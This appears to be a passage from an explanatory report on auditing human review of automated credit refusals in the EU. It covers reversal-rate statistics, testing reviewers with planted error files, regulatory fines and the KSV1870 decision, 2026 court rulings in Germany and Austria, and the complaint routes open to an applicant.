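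The time spent on a case is hard to interpret without knowing the type of case, since some errors are obvious at once. An average can also hide very short reviews. If 1,200 reviews take 12 minutes on average, 700 of them may have taken about 20 minutes and the other 500 less than 30 seconds. Recorded time also includes interruptions, such as phone calls.

Records of which documents a reviewer opened are better evidence of a token review than of a real one. If an applicant sent a receipt and nobody opened it before the bank confirmed the refusal, the reviewer almost certainly didn't consider it. But a reviewer who opened it may not have read it. An auditor can count the cases in which an applicant sent a document that nobody opened.

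The reviewer's recorded reasons should refer to something in the applicant's file. The same sentence in 900 of 1,000 decisions is suspicious, though a standard sentence can suit simple cases. Varied wording is no longer good evidence that someone reviewed each case individually, since a language model can write a different paragraph for every file. An auditor therefore has to compare a sample of the reasons with the documents in those files.

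Differences in reversal rates between groups also need careful interpretation. Suppose reviewers reverse 12% of contested refusals for applicants over 30 but only 6% for younger ones. The reviewers may be treating young people unfairly, or young people may send new evidence less often. Comparing only cases with the same reason code and similar documents helps separate the two explanations.

Repayment data cover only the loans that reviewers granted. If 100 of these borrowers had an average estimated default risk of 16% and only ten default, the reviewers may have chosen well, although six fewer defaults than expected could still be luck. The bank also has to wait a year or more for this result.

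### Why a 2% reversal rate proves little

Suppose a bank refuses 30,000 applications in a month, reviews 1,200 of them on request and reverses 24, or 2% of those reviewed. The table shows three situations that would produce this rate, assuming all 24 reversals are correct.

| Situation | Wrong refusals among all 30,000 | Wrong refusals among the 1,200 reviewed | Share of the reviewed errors that reviewers corrected |
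|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | 30 | 25 | 96% |
| The reviewers are passive | 300 | 240 | 10% |
| Few wronged applicants complain | 900 | 25 | 96% |

The reviewers do excellent work in the first and last situations, but in the last, 875 wrongly refused people never reach them. In the second, the reviewers miss 216 of the 240 errors in the cases they review. A regulator who sees only the 2% figure cannot tell which situation a bank is in.

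Independent experts can find out by re-examining a random sample of the upheld refusals. A sample of 200 would contain about 37 errors if the reviewers were passive, but probably none in the other two situations. To detect wronged applicants who did not complain, the experts would also have to sample uncontested refusals. In the last situation, 300 of those would include about nine errors. Uncontested refusals are harder to examine because the experts have to ask the applicants for evidence that nobody has collected.

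A high reversal rate doesn't prove that reviews were real either. A rate of 30% may come from careful reviewers and a poor model, or from reviewers who approve loans to meet a sales target. A sudden change can be more informative. If the rate falls from 10% to 2% just after the bank halves the time allowed per case, while the model and the mix of complaints stay the same, the reviewers are probably missing errors they used to catch.

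### Testing with planted errors

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by giving them files with known errors. A test team might copy an old application from a borrower who repaid, replace the name and other identifying details, and add a false default to the copied bureau report. The team would then attach a receipt showing that the debt was paid and submit the file as an ordinary complaint. It would keep a list of the planted files so it could stop any payment and keep the invented debts out of real records.

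Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. Another 60 files of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for estimating the range of plausible rates, uses the observed rate p = 0.75, the number of files n = 60, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 73.5%

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 10.7 percentage points

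The interval therefore runs from about 63% to 84%. A token review would have caught almost none of the errors, so this is strong evidence that the reviewers do not simply confirm every refusal.

Catching these errors does not yet show good judgement, because a reviewer who approved every file would have caught all 60. The test also needs files in which the refusal was right, such as one with a receipt for a different debt. If reviewers wrongly reverse three of 60 such refusals, their error rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%. That interval is too wide to show whether overrides make the bank money, since in the earlier example a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% turned the bank's gain into a loss.

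The catch rate may also differ widely by type of error. The 75% could come from catching 38 of 40 false bureau entries but only seven of 20 cases in which the model did not account for a new job. The result is also weak evidence about individual employees. If six reviewers handled ten planted files each and one of them caught seven, the interval for her catch rate is about 40% to 89%.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, especially when the applicant has no receipt. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also work more carefully than usual. A bank can reduce these problems by modelling the planted errors on past complaints and spreading them over busy and quiet weeks. Testing about 290 files would narrow the confidence interval to roughly five percentage points either side. To test for discrimination, the team can submit the same file under different names, even if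 the bank holds no data on its applicants' ethnic origin.

### Hamburg's fine over refused credit cards

Regulators have so far punished lenders more readily for poor explanations than for poor reviews. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them and give them access to information.

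The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked hard to improve how it handled such requests. The company accepted the fine. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023, also for a lack of transparency about an automatic credit card refusal (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023).

Neither fine sets a standard for human review. The Hamburg announcement does not mention any customer asking for human intervention, or any order to decide the applications again. But a review is most likely to help customers with good credit, and without an explanation these customers did not know what to contest.

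On the day of the SCHUFA judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the broader position that automated decisions must not play a decisive role (*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications*, 2023). A bank whose reviewers confirm almost every refusal would struggle to show that it meets this standard.

### The KSV1870 decision

The Austrian customer who was refused within a minute had wanted a contract for electricity and gas. The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, had obtained the customer's credit score from the credit bureau KSV1870. According to the customer, the score was 403, on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk. A later letter from the supplier suggested that its system refused everyone with a score of 400 or more.

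In its decision of 25 September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde found that the supplier and the bureau, KSV1870, had each made an automated decision. KSV1870 had breached Article 22 of the GDPR because it had no contract with the customer, no consent from him and no law that authorised the scoring. KSV1870 argued that the refusal predated the SCHUFA judgment, but the authority replied that the court's interpretation also applies to earlier cases. The authority also found that neither company had explained the decision properly.

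The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about this customer for automated decisions without his consent, and gave both companies four weeks to explain the logic to him. The ban covers only him, and the authority imposed no fine in this decision. noyb (2025), the data protection organisation that represented him, reported that the decision was not final and expected the companies to appeal. A timely appeal normally suspends such a decision.

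The authority found the supplier's automatic refusal lawful because it considered automation necessary for the contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them manually at 30 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. This calculation assumes employees would check every application. The authority did not consider automating only the approvals, which would leave fewer applications to check.

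The authority was also lenient about the human review. After the customer objected, the supplier looked at his case again and offered him a more expensive tariff. The offer came 12 weeks after the refusal, but only 26 days after he asked the supplier for information about the decision. By then he had signed a contract with a competitor on worse terms than he originally wanted. The authority held that the supplier had respected his right to human intervention because he was able to present his case and received an offer.

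In its reasoning on this point, the authority did not discuss who had reviewed the case, what that person had read or whether she could have granted the original tariff. It used the timing to show that no person had made the first decision, but did not test the second decision in the same way. If it had applied the EU guidelines' criteria for a meaningful review, it would have had to ask about the reviewer's authority and the data she considered.

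KSV1870 also treated one of the customer's letters as a request for correction, manually re-examined his score and improved it. This shows that a person at the bureau could change the result, but the change came too late to save the contract.

### Court cases in 2026

The credit cases that reached the highest German and Austrian courts in 2026 were about access to information. On 21 October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on claims by four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the court overturned judgments in their favour because the Dresden appeal court had not established whether the scores had disadvantaged them, which it must now examine. The Federal Court of Justice also found SCHUFA's 2023 answers inadequate.

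The ruling makes it easier to prove that a score mattered. A claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, courts will then presume that the score was decisive, whereas several higher regional courts previously required more. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* notes that SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the bank refused her because of an affordability rule. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* welcomes the easier proof but objects that people get the fuller explanation only after a score has harmed them.

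A law that took effect on 20 November 2026 largely resolves this objection for German scores. According to Reuters, it requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not a contract has failed.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also requires a specific decision. A mail-order company had queried a man's score in 2019, and a lower court ruled in his favour. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling on 11 June because the lower court had found only that such scores could lead to a refusal. The man had first asked the bureau for information in April 2021 and still had no final answer more than five years later.

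An earlier ruling by the same court, from March, limits the evidence an applicant can collect. According to *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026), which relies on the account of the winning credit bureau, CRIF, the right of access does not in itself entitle people to documents or internal system information. An applicant therefore can't count on getting a bank's complete review log. She may still be able to find out when and why employees consulted her data, though generally not their names, as the CJEU held for a bank's customer in *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023).

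noyb also sued CRIF in June 2026, seeking an injunction against its collection and scoring of data. noyb claims that 90% of the scores depend mainly on address, gender and age (*Verein noyb*, 2026). It plans a separate collective action for damages and hopes to win €500 per person. According to Kurier's *Kreditauskunftsfirma vor Gericht*, CRIF denies that it collected data unlawfully and relies on its legitimate interest in assessing credit risk. Even if noyb wins, the injunction will not require any lender to reopen a refusal.

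### Where an applicant can complain

Suppose the bank answers the applicant with 584 points in one sentence and ignores her receipt. She has several places to turn.

| Route | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the lender | A new review, corrected data or the loan itself | The lender judges its own work |
| Ombudsman | A proposed settlement, which some schemes make binding on the lender in smaller disputes | May decline to judge a commercial decision |
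| Data protection authority | An order to answer her request or correct data, a ban on processing, or a fine | Cannot award damages or grant a loan |
| Financial supervisor | Inspections and changes to the lender's procedures | Does not decide her individual claim |
| Court | An order to review, explain or correct, and damages | Cost and delay |

A complaint to the lender is the quickest route and normally the only one that can get her the loan. She should say that nobody addressed the receipt and ask for a different reviewer. She should also keep her application, the refusal and a copy of her bureau data, which can show when the bank received her score.

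The data protection authority can require the bank to hand over its logs, which the applicant can't easily do herself. The authority's powers are clearest when the decision was solely automated. If an officer made the decision, the applicant's right to a review comes from the national law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive. A data protection authority can enforce that right more readily in Germany, where the data protection act probably contains it, than in Austria, where the draft placed it in the consumer credit statute. If the authority rejects her complaint, the applicant can go to court. PwC's *EuGH*, a summary of CJEU rulings from December 2023, notes that national courts must be able to review an authority's binding decision in full.

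Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, is more useful against a pattern of empty reviews. Since 20 November 2026, it has monitored whether banks' procedures prevent serious, lasting or repeated breaches of consumer protection rules that could affect many people. It can inspect banks on site and examine staff qualifications and harmful pay incentives. A bank that cuts reviewers' bonuses for defaults but never for wrong refusals might attract its attention. However, the FMA stresses that it is neither a court nor an arbitration body.

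### Who has to prove that the review was real?

The bank bears most of the burden of proof before an authority. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they follow its principles, and the authority can investigate on its own initiative. A bank that kept no record of a review will struggle to show that it took place. The Amsterdam court took a similar view of Uber, which could not show that its employees' checks were more than symbolic.

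In a civil court, the applicant generally has to prove the facts her claim depends on. The German presumption helps her show that a bureau's score was decisive. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), an earlier lower-court ruling, went further in one respect by presuming that a company relies on a score if it pays for the bureau's services. By contrast, OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) required proof in the individual case before it would stop a bureau from scoring someone.

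None of these presumptions covers the quality of a later review. An applicant in Germany can argue that the bank owed her a review and must prove it provided one, since general civil law puts that burden on whoever owes something. She can also argue that the bank must at least describe the review in detail, because only the bank knows what its reviewer did. The bank may reply that its letter upholding the refusal is proof enough. If a court accepted this, a one-sentence letter would satisfy the right. Colorado's rules, by contrast, at least require specific evidence from a company that declines a review.

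### Can anyone order the bank to lend?

An applicant normally cannot force a bank to lend. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give the applicant a right to a review, but the bank remains free to choose whom it contracts with. A court can order the bank to examine the receipt, and may order a second review if the first was not a real one, but the court does not decide the result itself.

If the bank has already entered into the loan agreement, however, the applicant can insist on it unless the bank has a legal ground to withdraw. The Austrian energy customer might have been able to argue this, since the authority described his contract as cancelled a minute after it was formed. In some countries, a refusal that breaches discrimination law may also support a claim to a contract, although German lawyers disagree about whether it does in Germany.

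Otherwise, the closest substitute is damages for the extra cost of a loan from another lender. The applicant's receipt, the corrected score of 619 and evidence that she could afford the instalments would help her prove that a proper review would have led to approval. An applicant who relied on a new job would find this much harder to prove, because the reviewer could have considered the job carefully and still refused.
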